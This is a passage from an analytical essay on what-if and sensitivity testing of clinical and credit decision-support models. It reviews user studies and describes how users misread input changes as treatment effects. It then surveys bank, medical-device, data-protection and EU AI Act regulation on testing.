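The interviews suggest some reasons why the editor helped so little. Ten participants used it to test a specific idea about the model, and six tried several small edits to see how easily the prediction changed. One of the six became doubtful of the model after seeing its prediction switch quickly between two classes, which is a good use of a what-if test. But five participants sometimes couldn't explain the result of an edit, usually when they expected the prediction to move towards an abnormal class and it moved towards normal instead. The model had learned the rare classes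 poorly, and one of them made up only 0.8% of the data. The students often couldn't think of anything to test.

### Understanding, trust, time and accuracy

Most other studies tested several features together, or a kind of interaction other than what-if testing. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied AICare, which charts a patient's risk over time, ranks the risk factors and adds a summary written by a language model. Users could explore the patient's record but not change it, and the team lists editing as future work.

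*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated system that predicted bloodstream infection. In the interactive version, doctors typed in values from the case description, which is data entry rather than what-if testing. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied intensive-care clinicians who received an AI's advice on treating sepsis, along with a chart of alternative treatments that they could read but not change.

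| Study | Participants | Could users vary the inputs? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 14 doctors and students | Yes, on one interface | The same interface without the editor |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 56 health workers and 51 patients | Yes, among other features | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | 16 clinicians | No | A static record without AI |
| Katzburg and colleagues | 47 doctors | No, they only typed in given values | The same values already filled in |
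| Sivaraman and colleagues | 24 clinicians | No | No AI, or a recommendation in text only |

The diabetes dashboard provides the most evidence on whether users understand what-if tools. When testing the first prototype, six of 11 health workers couldn't say whether the system would show the effect of a lower blood sugar. The team then marked the interactive charts with icons. In the second study, between 73% and 100% of health workers and between 65% and 88% of patients answered each type of question correctly. All 45 health workers gave acceptable advice on lowering a patient's risk, but 31% of them couldn't justify it properly. The study had no comparison group, and Bhattacharya and colleagues say they did not analyse the features separately, so it is unclear how much the what-if feature contributed. They cite a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues as evidence that interactive interfaces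 improve understanding among non-experts.

Trust is easier to raise than understanding, though the results conflict. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by how much people relied on an AI, because questionnaires can be unreliable. Some participants saw a counterfactual with a single value, and others saw one with a range of values. Compared with no explanation, ranges increased reliance significantly. Single values increased it too, but not significantly, so the study doesn't establish that ranges work better. The effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid important facts about the case. Relying more on an AI helps only when it is more likely to be right than the person.

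In the bloodstream infection study, typing in the values did not change how often doctors agreed with the system. Doctors who rated the system as more interactive trusted it more, but people who already like a system may rate everything about it more highly. All the predictions were correct, so the study couldn't detect misplaced trust. Similarly, Sivaraman and colleagues found that explaining the AI's reasoning raised its usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, but clinicians followed its advice no more often.

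AICare had no clear effect on how long clinicians took per case. The 12 with usable screen recordings averaged 118 seconds with it and 113 without. Clinicians' ratings of their mental workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100 with AICare. If users could also edit the inputs, each change they tried would take more time.

The same study has usable accuracy results from eight clinicians, who each judged five cases with AICare and five without. They got 29 of 40 right with the system and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. But confidence across all 16 participants showed a statistically significant rise, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, so a hospital that surveyed only its users' confidence would probably have considered the system a success.

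These studies do not show that what-if testing improves decisions. The only study to isolate its effect found no measurable gain, and it involved just 14 people classifying single heartbeats. I would rather see a trial that gave clinicians cases close to the treatment threshold, where they could learn the most from a what-if test.

### A changed input is not a treatment

The most serious mistake is to read a change in the prediction as the effect of an action. One health worker who tried the diabetes dashboard said that after a change in blood sugar, patients "can see how it improves their health". It is easy to read the dashboard this way because it shows an estimated fall in risk for each suggestion. But the model learned from records of people with different blood sugar levels, not from an experiment that changed those levels.

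Two probabilities are involved, and they can differ:

P(event | pressure = 120)

P(event | do(pressure = 120))

A risk score estimates the risk among people who resemble the patient and have a blood pressure of 120. This can differ from the risk the patient would have if an intervention lowered their pressure to 120. The two are equal only under causal assumptions, including that no hidden difference between people with high and low pressure affects their risk.

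Suppose the heart risk formula also adds 0.4 to the log-odds if the patient takes a blood pressure drug. A positive weight is plausible because doctors prescribe the drug to people who have had high blood pressure for years. The doctor tries four versions of the 60-year-old's record.

| Pressure entered | Takes the drug | Risk shown |
|---|---|---|
| 140 mmHg | No | 10.9% |
| 120 mmHg | No | 7.6% |
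| 140 mmHg | Yes | 15.4% |
| 120 mmHg | Yes | 10.9% |

The drug appears to cut the risk by almost a third if the doctor changes only the blood pressure, but appears to do nothing if the doctor also enters that the patient is taking it. Neither comparison measures the drug's effect. If trials showed that the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes in patients like this one, the best estimate of the patient's risk on the drug would be 0.75 × 10.9%, or 8.2%.

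The same sliders can, however, correctly show whether a measurement error changed the recommendation. If the doctor suspects that a badly fitted cuff caused the reading of 140, they can enter 130 to see what the software would have recommended with that reading. This test doesn't simulate treating the patient, so it needs no assumption about causes.

Lending is more complicated because a customer may care about the score itself. If a lender's formula counts card debt, paying off 2,000 will change the score, whether or not it makes the customer less likely to default. The size of the change also depends on where the money comes from. Suppose the lender refuses applicants whose estimated probability of default is above 8%, and a simulator shows an applicant at 9% that removing the debt would lower her estimate to 7.5%. If she pays the debt from her savings and the formula counts those too,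 her estimate might fall only to 8.3%, and the lender would still refuse her. A simulator should therefore let customers specify where the money will come from.

A clinician who takes a figure from a what-if slider and writes "treatment will lower risk to 7.6%" has probably mistaken a prediction for the effect of treatment. Better wording on the screen would help. "People with these values and a blood pressure of 120 have a predicted risk of 7.6%" is clumsier than "lower your blood pressure to 120", but it is accurate. To show the effect of a drug or a new repayment plan, the interface should use a separate estimate from trials or a causal analysis.

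### Trying values until the model agrees

A user who dislikes a recommendation can keep changing inputs until it flips. Suppose a case has ten doubtful inputs, and each has a 10% chance that a change within its plausible range would produce the answer the user wants. If those chances are independent, a user who tries all ten will find at least one such change in about 65% of cases (1 − 0.9^10). A note that the recommendation "changes if the income is slightly higher" means little if the user tried nine other inputs first and didn't report them.

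The log can reveal this habit, because the trials all move towards the result the user prefers and stop as soon as the recommendation flips. In lending, if a loan officer raises an applicant's income in steps of 500 until the software approves the loan, and then submits that figure, the incomes on approved applications may also cluster just above the flip point. What-if trials should therefore run on a copy that can't overwrite the record, and the lender should check submitted incomes against payslips.

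Users can also create impossible cases without noticing. For example, a doctor may lower a patient's weight but not the body mass index (weight divided by the square of height). The interface should recalculate linked values and reject contradictory ones. It should also warn the user when a case is possible but unlike anything in the training data. Suresh and colleagues note that an automatic search can return unrealistic examples too. They suggest using the search to propose changes and having an expert choose the sensible ones.

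### Trusting a model because it responds

A model's predictions can change in the expected direction and still be badly wrong. Suppose a programming error adds 1 to every patient's log-odds in the heart risk formula. The 60-year-old's predicted risk is then 25.0% instead of 10.9%. Moving the slider to lower the blood pressure to 120 reduces the predicted risk to 18.2%, as the doctor expects. The error would show up only if someone compared the predictions with what happened to real patients.

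Participants in the heartbeat study gained confidence this way. One said, "If I can predict what's going to happen I'm more likely to be confident". This participant was looking at a beat the model had labelled ventricular ectopic, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The participant took narrowness as a sign of that type and predicted that stretching the beat would make the model label it normal. It did, which made the participant more confident in the original label. But another participant pointed out that the main spike in a ventricular ectopic beat is typically broad. Unless the first participant meant a different part of the trace, the model's response had reinforced a mistaken medical belief.

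Stability can mislead in the same way. Another participant felt good about the model because it still classified a normal heartbeat as normal after several edits. This is mild evidence in the model's favour, but a model that never changes its answer would also pass this test. A user should therefore also try at least one change that ought to alter the result.

### A short protocol for one case

Five steps guard against these mistakes. They follow from the reasoning above, and a hospital or lender that adopts them should check whether they improve its decisions.

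1. Before looking at the recommendation, record a judgement and how confident you are in it.
2. List the doubtful inputs and write down a range for each, using repeat measurements or documents where possible.
3. Try both ends of each range, first one input at a time and then together, and keep linked values consistent.
4. Log every trial, including those that changed nothing.
5. If the recommendation flips within the ranges, measure again, get a second opinion or set the advice aside.

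Recording a judgement before seeing the model's answer makes it harder to adopt that answer without noticing. One doctor in the heartbeat study began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had labelled it normal, and found reasons to agree with the model, which was wrong. But people who have committed to a judgement may dismiss good advice. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, experiments have found that experienced clinicians often dismiss advice regardless of its quality.

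For the 60-year-old, measurement errors with standard deviations of 8 mmHg and 0.35 mmol/L give 95% ranges of about 124 to 156 mmHg and 4.3 to 5.7 mmol/L. The complete log is short and uses the original formula without the drug.

| Pressure | Cholesterol | Risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (recorded) | 5.0 (recorded) | 10.9% | Treat |
| 124 | 5.0 | 8.2% | Do not treat |
| 156 | 5.0 | 14.4% | Treat |
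| 140 | 4.3 | 9.7% | Do not treat |
| 140 | 5.7 | 12.2% | Treat |
| 124 | 4.3 | 7.3% | Do not treat |
| 156 | 5.7 | 16.1% | Treat |

Testing only the lowest and highest values is enough here because the risk rises steadily with both inputs, but it isn't enough for a model whose recommendation can flip more than once within a range.

Seven rows may still be too many for a busy clinic. The clinicians who used AICare spent about two minutes on each case, so an extra minute of testing would make each case half again as long. The software can run the tests itself and alert the doctor only when the recommendation flips within the agreed ranges. This also removes the temptation to search for a preferred answer, since the doctor no longer chooses which values to try. The doctor would still need a way to add doubts that the software has no record of, such as when a patient seems confused about which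 drugs they take.

### After a flip

If a what-if test flips a recommendation, the recommendation depends on something doubtful, but that doesn't mean the opposite recommendation is right. The best response is usually to measure the doubtful input again, if a new measurement could settle the matter.

Suppose the doctor keeps cholesterol at 5.0, which puts the flip point at 135.1 mmHg, and takes a second blood pressure reading. If it is 156, the average is 148, and the standard deviation of its error is 8 / √2, or 5.7. The average is more than two standard deviations above the flip point, so measurement error in the pressure is unlikely to explain the recommendation to treat. If the second reading is 132, the average is 136, less than 1 mmHg above the flip point. The doctor would need more than 300 independent readings to distinguish those two values with 95% confidence, so further readings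 are not worth taking, and the doctor should ask how the patient feels about the side effects.

A lender can often resolve doubt about an applicant's income immediately by checking a payslip or bank statement. If the income varies from month to month, one document isn't enough, and the loan officer should look at a longer period.

A second opinion from a colleague is useful when the doubt is about judgement, such as whether a shadow on a scan matters. The colleague should see the case before seeing the software's recommendation or the first person's view. Having a colleague enter the same doubtful values into the same software adds nothing, because the answer will be the same.

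A clinician who sets the advice aside should decide from the remaining evidence, starting with the judgement recorded in step 1, and note the reason for doing so. This is sensible when there is no time to measure again or when the recommendation flips across most of the plausible range. Sometimes only part of the advice is doubtful. Many clinicians in the sepsis study followed one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another. But the AI had assessed fluids and blood pressure drugs in combination, so a clinician who accepts its fluid dose and rejects its drug dose may end up with a combination it rated poorly. The clinician should look up the rating for the new combination or decide on both doses without the AI.

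Customers have fewer options. An applicant who finds that a small change would reverse a refusal should first check whether the lender's information is correct. If it is wrong, she can send proof and ask for a new decision. If it is right, she should ask the lender whether the change would lead to approval before she empties a savings account or closes a card, because a simulator's estimate does not bind the lender.

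## What regulators in medicine and finance ask for now

Whether a lender or a software maker has to run any of these tests depends on the industry, the country and the kind of software. Drug companies face explicit requests for sensitivity analysis when they submit evidence from clinical trials or economic models. Makers and users of decision-support software mostly have broader duties, such as making the software robust or letting a person override it, and regulators let them choose the tests. American bank supervisors asked for sensitivity analysis by name for 15 years, then dropped it from their guidance in April 2026.

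Legal force varies too. A statute or regulation binds everyone within its scope, and an agency or court can penalise a breach. Guidance sets out what an agency considers good practice, and a firm does not break the law merely by departing from it.

### American bank guidance before and after April 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued the old guidance in 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the replacement on 17 April 2026 on behalf of all three agencies.

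| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Banks should use it "where appropriate" | No mention; testing may include a comparison of alternative assumptions and methods |
| Several inputs at once | Can reveal unexpected interactions | No mention |
| Extreme values | Banks benefit from testing them to find where the model fails | No mention |
| Test results | Managers should have a clear plan for using them | Changes to the model may be warranted if performance deteriorates |
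| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Size of bank | Over $1 billion in assets, in the FDIC's version | Mainly over $30 billion |
| Generative AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Under the version of the old guidance that the FDIC adopted, banks were to make small changes to inputs and parameter values and check that the outputs stayed within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change in the outputs could mean the model was unstable. Banks were also to repeat the analysis periodically once the model was in use.

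A bank could follow this advice closely and still miss decisions that flipped. The guidance defined a model's output as a quantitative estimate and advised banks to check how much that estimate moved, not how many decisions changed. A correction that raised an applicant's probability of default from 7.8% to 8.1% could pass this check and still turn an approval into a refusal if the threshold were 8%.

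The 2026 text, which the FDIC issued jointly with the other two agencies, suggests a shorter list of tests, including trying the model on new data, comparing alternative assumptions and methods, and assessing the quality and relevance of the inputs. A bank following this list might compare loan decisions at a 60% and an 80% loss rate, or check whether a different kind of model gives the same answers. But it might never test what happens if an applicant's income is slightly wrong, because it can assess the quality of an input without varying it.

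The agencies also dropped their advice on overrides, cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output. In 2011 they told banks to record the reasons for overrides and to treat a high override rate as a sign that the model may need revision. A bank that no longer keeps those records loses an inexpensive source of evidence about which recommendations its loan officers distrust.

The new text doesn't stop banks from continuing the old tests. The agencies still want independent experts to challenge models. They also still want banks to validate models bought from vendors, though they accept that a vendor may not share its code. A bank can vary a model's inputs without seeing the code if the vendor lets it submit test cases.

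### What American supervisors can enforce

The 2026 guidance states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

The disclaimer changes less than it appears to, because the three agencies' 2021 rules, which the new text cites, already prevented examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

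A bank with $50 billion in assets breaks no rule if it never varies the inputs of its mortgage model. Supervisors could intervene if the model's errors caused losses large enough to endanger the bank. Refusing a hundred creditworthy applicants because of a score that small input changes would alter would not endanger it, and the agencies' 2026 guidance puts less emphasis on such cases than their 2011 guidance did. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, including poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation, but in 2026 they narrowed this to adverse financial consequences. The refused applicants would have to rely on consumer protection and fair lending laws.

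The new text also narrows the scope by excluding simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit score fitted to past loans is clearly a model, but a rule that refuses everyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 40% may not be if the bank adopted it by custom. Such a rule can still reverse a decision, just as a score can.

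The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 text on how examiners should review credit-scoring models. The bulletin also mentions that the OCC told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

### Language models and agents at banks

The 2011 guidance covered only methods with quantitative output, so it was already a poor fit for a language model that processes a loan application and writes a recommendation. For more qualitative methods, the agencies asked for rigorous controls but named no tests. The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which includes systems that can carry out actions themselves. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance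 on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI on their own.

In April the agencies promised to publish, "in the near future", a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. Such a request collects comments to help the agencies decide whether to act, and imposes no duties. On 12 June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned. It had probably not appeared by mid-November. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's review of what supervisors had done since April, is dated 16 November and does not mention it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a different request, in which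 the FDIC asks how it should examine banks' computer systems and cybersecurity.

Examiners have begun asking banks about AI without waiting for the comments. According to CNA's unnamed sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve used routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. They also asked about vendors, client data and whether the bank could shut a system down. At that stage, supervisors were gathering information and had not prescribed tests.

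On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI, including its use in credit decisions, payments and customer service. The OCC announced the framework in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new name for AI and does not imply that a system outperforms people. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the framework the first from a federal bank regulator to be specific to AI.

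The framework creates no new standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that its wording is largely permissive, often describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. No rule in it settles whether a bank must rerun a language model on reworded applications.

The OCC recognises that checking a system once may not be enough if its answers vary from run to run, or if a vendor can change it without the bank's knowledge. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation to this variation. A bank could therefore run the same case repeatedly, which it needs to do before it can measure the effect of a changed input.

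National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the kinds of testing the OCC mentions, including adversarial and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and tests in which one language model grades another's answers. The list does not include sensitivity analysis. An adversarial test may include reworded applications, but a tester who looks for the worst answer will not learn how often ordinary changes in wording flip a decision.

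How closely an examiner looks depends mainly on what could go wrong. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). The framework has four illustrative tiers of risk. The lowest is for tools under full human control that handle no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous systems with a large effect on consumers or on the bank's finances.

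Under this approach, software that only advises a loan officer will often count as less risky than software that refuses loans automatically. This is reasonable if the officer can recognise a doubtful recommendation. In the heartbeat study described earlier, doctors and students agreed with many of the model's wrong predictions, so a person's approval is weak protection by itself. According to National Law Review, the OCC anticipates part of this problem, noting that reviewers may need enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output, and that a large volume of approvals can undermine their oversight. Showing an officer that a refusal would become an approval if the applicant earned 1% more gives them better information than the refusal alone.

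The National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence, such as records of inputs, approvals and system changes, to reconstruct important outputs. Those records would also make sensitivity tests possible later. If a customer complains, for example, the bank could resubmit her application with one figure corrected. It would also need access to the version of the model that made the original decision, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether the correction or a model update caused a different answer.

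State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, usually alongside a federal agency. In September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use to inspect AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Like the OCC's framework, these materials are a tool for examiners.

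### Britain, Canada and tools for investors

In Britain, supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), in effect since May 2024, lists sensitivity testing among the ways to check that a model already in use remains robust and stable. The American agencies have dropped this method. The PRA also defines a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative output, so a written recommendation from a language model can fall within the statement's scope. That would have been doubtful under the old American definition.

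SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It sets expectations and is not binding, but a firm that ignored it would have to show that it met the PRA's binding rules on risk management some other way.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to federally regulated institutions, including banks and insurers, and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. OSFI sets out principles for managing models from design to retirement and expects closer control of riskier ones, but it does not prescribe one set of tests for every model.

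The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine or suspend its members, generally forbids American brokerage firms to show projections to ordinary customers. Its Rule 2214 makes an exception for interactive tools that estimate the likelihood of different investment outcomes, including tools that investors use themselves. The firm must describe the tool's method, limitations and key assumptions, and explain that results may vary with each use and over time.

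The rule requires firms to disclose key assumptions but doesn't require sensitivity analysis. For example, a hypothetical tool might give a saver an 85% chance that her money will last through retirement if her investments earn 6% a year. The firm has to disclose the 6% if it is a key assumption, but it doesn't have to show that the chance drops to 68% at 5%. A customer may discover this if the tool lets her change the return, but many people will leave the figure unchanged.

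### A customer's right to an explanation

European data protection law comes closest to giving individuals a sensitivity analysis of their own case. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the check had reached that result.

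The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the company responsible must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

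The earlier loan applicant had an estimated probability of default of 9%, above the lender's limit of 8%. The lender could give her an explanation of this kind: "With 2,000 less card debt and everything else unchanged, your estimate would have been 7.5% and we would have approved the loan." She can then check whether the recorded debt is correct. Like a simulator's estimate, the explanation doesn't guarantee that she will get the loan if she then pays off the 2,000.

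The Court offered this as one acceptable kind of explanation and did not require every company to use it. It also did not specify which of the many possible changes a lender should report. If the lender mentions only income, an applicant whose file contains somebody else's debt may never discover the mistake. The suggestion covers only personal data, not assumptions such as how much the lender recovers after a default. An applicant could receive a complete explanation of her data without learning that a slightly lower loss estimate would have raised the threshold and changed the decision.

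The ruling binds national courts and applies to organisations that make automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In the *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency therefore can't always avoid the duty by saying that the bank made the final decision. If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may not have this right. An agency that claims its method is a trade secret must disclose the method to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in disclosure.

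American law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. "Too much debt relative to income" can be a valid reason, and the lender doesn't have to say how much less debt would have led to approval.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require developers of high-risk systems to make them appropriately accurate and robust, and to ensure that they perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, and medical device software that needs approval from an independent body. These systems will also have to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them.

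A badly fitted blood pressure cuff or a debt counted twice could well qualify as an error of this kind, but the Act doesn't mention sensitivity analysis or state how many recommendations may flip. The Commission has asked European standards bodies to write technical standards that make the Act's general duties more specific. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard will be presumed to comply, so those standards will largely determine whether anyone has to count how many recommendations flip.

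Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too readily, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. The hospital or bank must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. What-if testing could help them meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require an interface that offers it.

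Neither article yet applied to these systems in December 2026. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Once the articles apply, a breach could cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

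Until then, lenders in the EU have to follow data protection and consumer credit law. Makers of medical software also have to follow the EU's device law.

### Software for clinicians

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires makers to design device software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use, and to verify and validate it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs a review by an independent body before sale. Authorities can order a product off the market if it doesn't comply.

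Repeatability is a demanding requirement for a language model, because its answers to the same input can vary. If a product recommends a statin in 95% of runs and no statin in the other 5%, its maker would have to explain why that is repeatable enough for the intended use. The regulation doesn't set a limit on how often the recommendation may differ between runs. It doesn't mention sensitivity analysis either, but a reviewer could still ask for one as part of the evidence that the software performs reliably.

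In the United States, the duties depend first on whether the software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. To be excluded, the software must support health professionals, must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

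The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained these conditions in 2022 guidance, which it revised in January 2026. The revision is more lenient toward some software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version advised developers to tell clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Such warnings help with doubtful inputs, but they don't show whether the recommendation would change if somebody supplied a missing value.

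For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what makers should submit, including evidence of performance in relevant groups of patients and a description of the product's limitations. FDA guidance is not binding, but makers of higher-risk devices have good reason to follow it. They need the agency's permission to sell their devices, and the FDA can withhold permission until it has enough evidence that a device is safe and effective.

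A separate set of American rules covers electronic health records. The health department's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers of certified record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the tools' inputs and validation results. Developers also had to analyse the risks to eight qualities, including robustness, and publish a summary of how they managed those risks. The rule did not name sensitivity analysis as the way to examine robustness.

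Certification is voluntary in principle, but hospitals need certified systems to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, so large vendors effectively need it. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement to supply this information about predictive tools. For a hospital that wants the information, writing the request into its contract with the vendor is safer than relying on the certification rules.

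### Trials and economic evaluations

Drug regulators are far more explicit. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, adopted its E9(R1) guideline. It defines sensitivity analysis as a series of analyses that explore whether a trial's conclusions hold if the assumptions behind the main analysis are wrong or the data have limitations. European and American regulators have adopted the guideline. It isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks having its evidence rejected.

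An invented trial with missing results illustrates the guideline's purpose. In the trial, 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo. The placebo group has 90 heart attacks. The drug group has 60 among the 950 patients who completed the trial, and the outcomes of the other 50 are unknown. The main analysis assumes that those 50 had the same risk as the patients who stayed, 6.3%, which adds about three heart attacks.

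Patients may have left because they felt worse, so the analyst tries assuming more heart attacks among the 50 who are missing. The difference between the groups is still statistically significant at the usual 5% level with six heart attacks among them, but not with seven. Seven would mean a 14% risk, a little over twice that of the patients who stayed. If doctors consider that plausible, the trial's result is fragile. The drug would still look better than the placebo on average until 30 of the 50 had a heart attack, so the company should report which conclusion it tested.

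The ICH prefers a structured approach in which the analyst specifies each change in assumptions. Changing several assumptions at once can make it hard to tell which one altered the result, so the ICH advises considering joint changes case by case. The American bank agencies, by contrast, stressed in 2011 that changing one input at a time might miss an interaction between inputs.

Besides writing clinical guidelines, England's NICE decides which new medicines the health service should pay for. In its 2022 methods manual, NICE tells companies to explore the uncertainty in their economic models, using probabilistic sensitivity analysis for uncertain values and separate scenarios for choices about the model's structure. As with the Australian committee PBAC, companies follow the manual because they want a favourable decision. When NICE recommends a medicine, the health service in England is normally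 required by law to fund it within three months.

These requirements apply to evidence about groups of patients. A statin can go through a trial with a planned sensitivity analysis, and then an economic evaluation that varies its price and benefits. But there may be no explicit requirement to check whether software that recommends for or against the statin for a 58-year-old with a blood pressure of 138 would recommend the same at 146. NICE evaluates some digital products, but an economic evaluation of decision-support software would test whether its average benefits justify its cost, not whether its recommendations for individual patients are robust.

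## Whether sensitivity checks should be required

A law requiring sensitivity checks on the heart risk software could place the duty on the developer, the hospital or the doctor. The developer would have to test the software before selling it, the hospital would have to test it on its own patients, or each doctor would have to run a what-if check before acting on a recommendation. In lending, the same duties would fall on the company that builds a credit score, the bank that uses it and the loan officer who sees the result.

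Evidence for one of these duties doesn't carry over to the others. A developer's test on thousands of old records can find a fault in the software, but it can't show whether a doctor with ten minutes per patient would make good use of a slider. The burden also differs, because a developer tests each version once, a hospital tests each version once at every site, and a doctor has to run a check for every patient.

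### A duty on developers

The main reason to require developers to run sensitivity checks is that an accurate model can still give unstable recommendations. In Riley and colleagues' study of heart attack deaths, the model built on only 500 patients had far less stable risk estimates but the slightly better ranking score, so a hospital that compared only ranking scores would have chosen it.

Felli and Hazen's objection that many flips do little harm is a good reason not to require zero flips. But it doesn't justify the small model's flips, which occurred even for patients well away from the threshold.

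People harmed when a recommendation flips usually can't detect it. An applicant who is refused can't see that an equally accurate model would have approved her. Developers therefore have a reason to report such disagreements between models, as Marx and colleagues propose. European customers can ask for an explanation of some automated decisions, but they have to suspect a problem first.

Comparable evidence in medicine already has to pass sensitivity checks. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment* (Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues, 2005) defended NICE's decision to require the analysis with every economic model, and its subtitle calls the analysis "not an optional extra". It seems odd to require this of a company that sells a statin but not of one whose software recommends who should take it. However, sensitivity analysis is needed more in health economics than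 in software, because a developer can check a risk score against past patients, while nobody can check a forecast of a new drug's lifetime costs before the decision.

A common objection to requiring sensitivity checks is that the company being tested chooses how far to vary each input. Bae, Lee and Bae (2022), in *How Sensitive is Sensitivity Analysis?*, examined 50 applications that drug companies made to South Korea's public insurer. The companies varied a numerical value in 679 tests. They picked the range arbitrarily in 48% of these, for example as 20% either way, and used a 95% confidence interval in only 14%. Only 26 of the 50 applications tested different values for how well the drug worked compared with the alternatives.

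Bae and colleagues, two of whom had sat on the committee that reviews such applications, think companies are tempted to understate uncertainty because uncertainty counts against them. They found that changing how a company projected survival beyond the end of a trial moved the cost-effectiveness result by a median of 11.8%. An earlier study with hypothetical data found 46.2%. The drugs and data differed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't prove that the companies chose narrow ranges on purpose.

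A software developer could easily choose convenient ranges too. Having someone else set the ranges would fix this, so the objection applies more to a badly written requirement than to requiring sensitivity checks at all.

Buyers may also mistake a pass for proof that the recommendations are correct. Software that recommends a statin to everyone would pass any test for flips. An opinion article in American Banker notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors, and warns that rules on paper can make a risk look addressed when it isn't. Developers should therefore have to publish accuracy and calibration next to the result, and describe the result narrowly, for example as "no flips in 300 cases when blood pressure changed by up to 20 mmHg" rather than "robust".

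### Whether required tests have changed decisions

NICE offers useful evidence on whether to require sensitivity checks, because it has required probabilistic sensitivity analysis since 2004 and publishes its decisions. Adalsteinsson and Toumi (2013), in *Benefits of probabilistic sensitivity analysis*, compared 31 of those decisions with the probability that each treatment was good value for money. When a report gave several probabilities, the table uses the one for the lowest value placed on a QALY.

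| Probability of good value | Recommended | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 2 | 8 |
| 40% or more | 17 | 4 |

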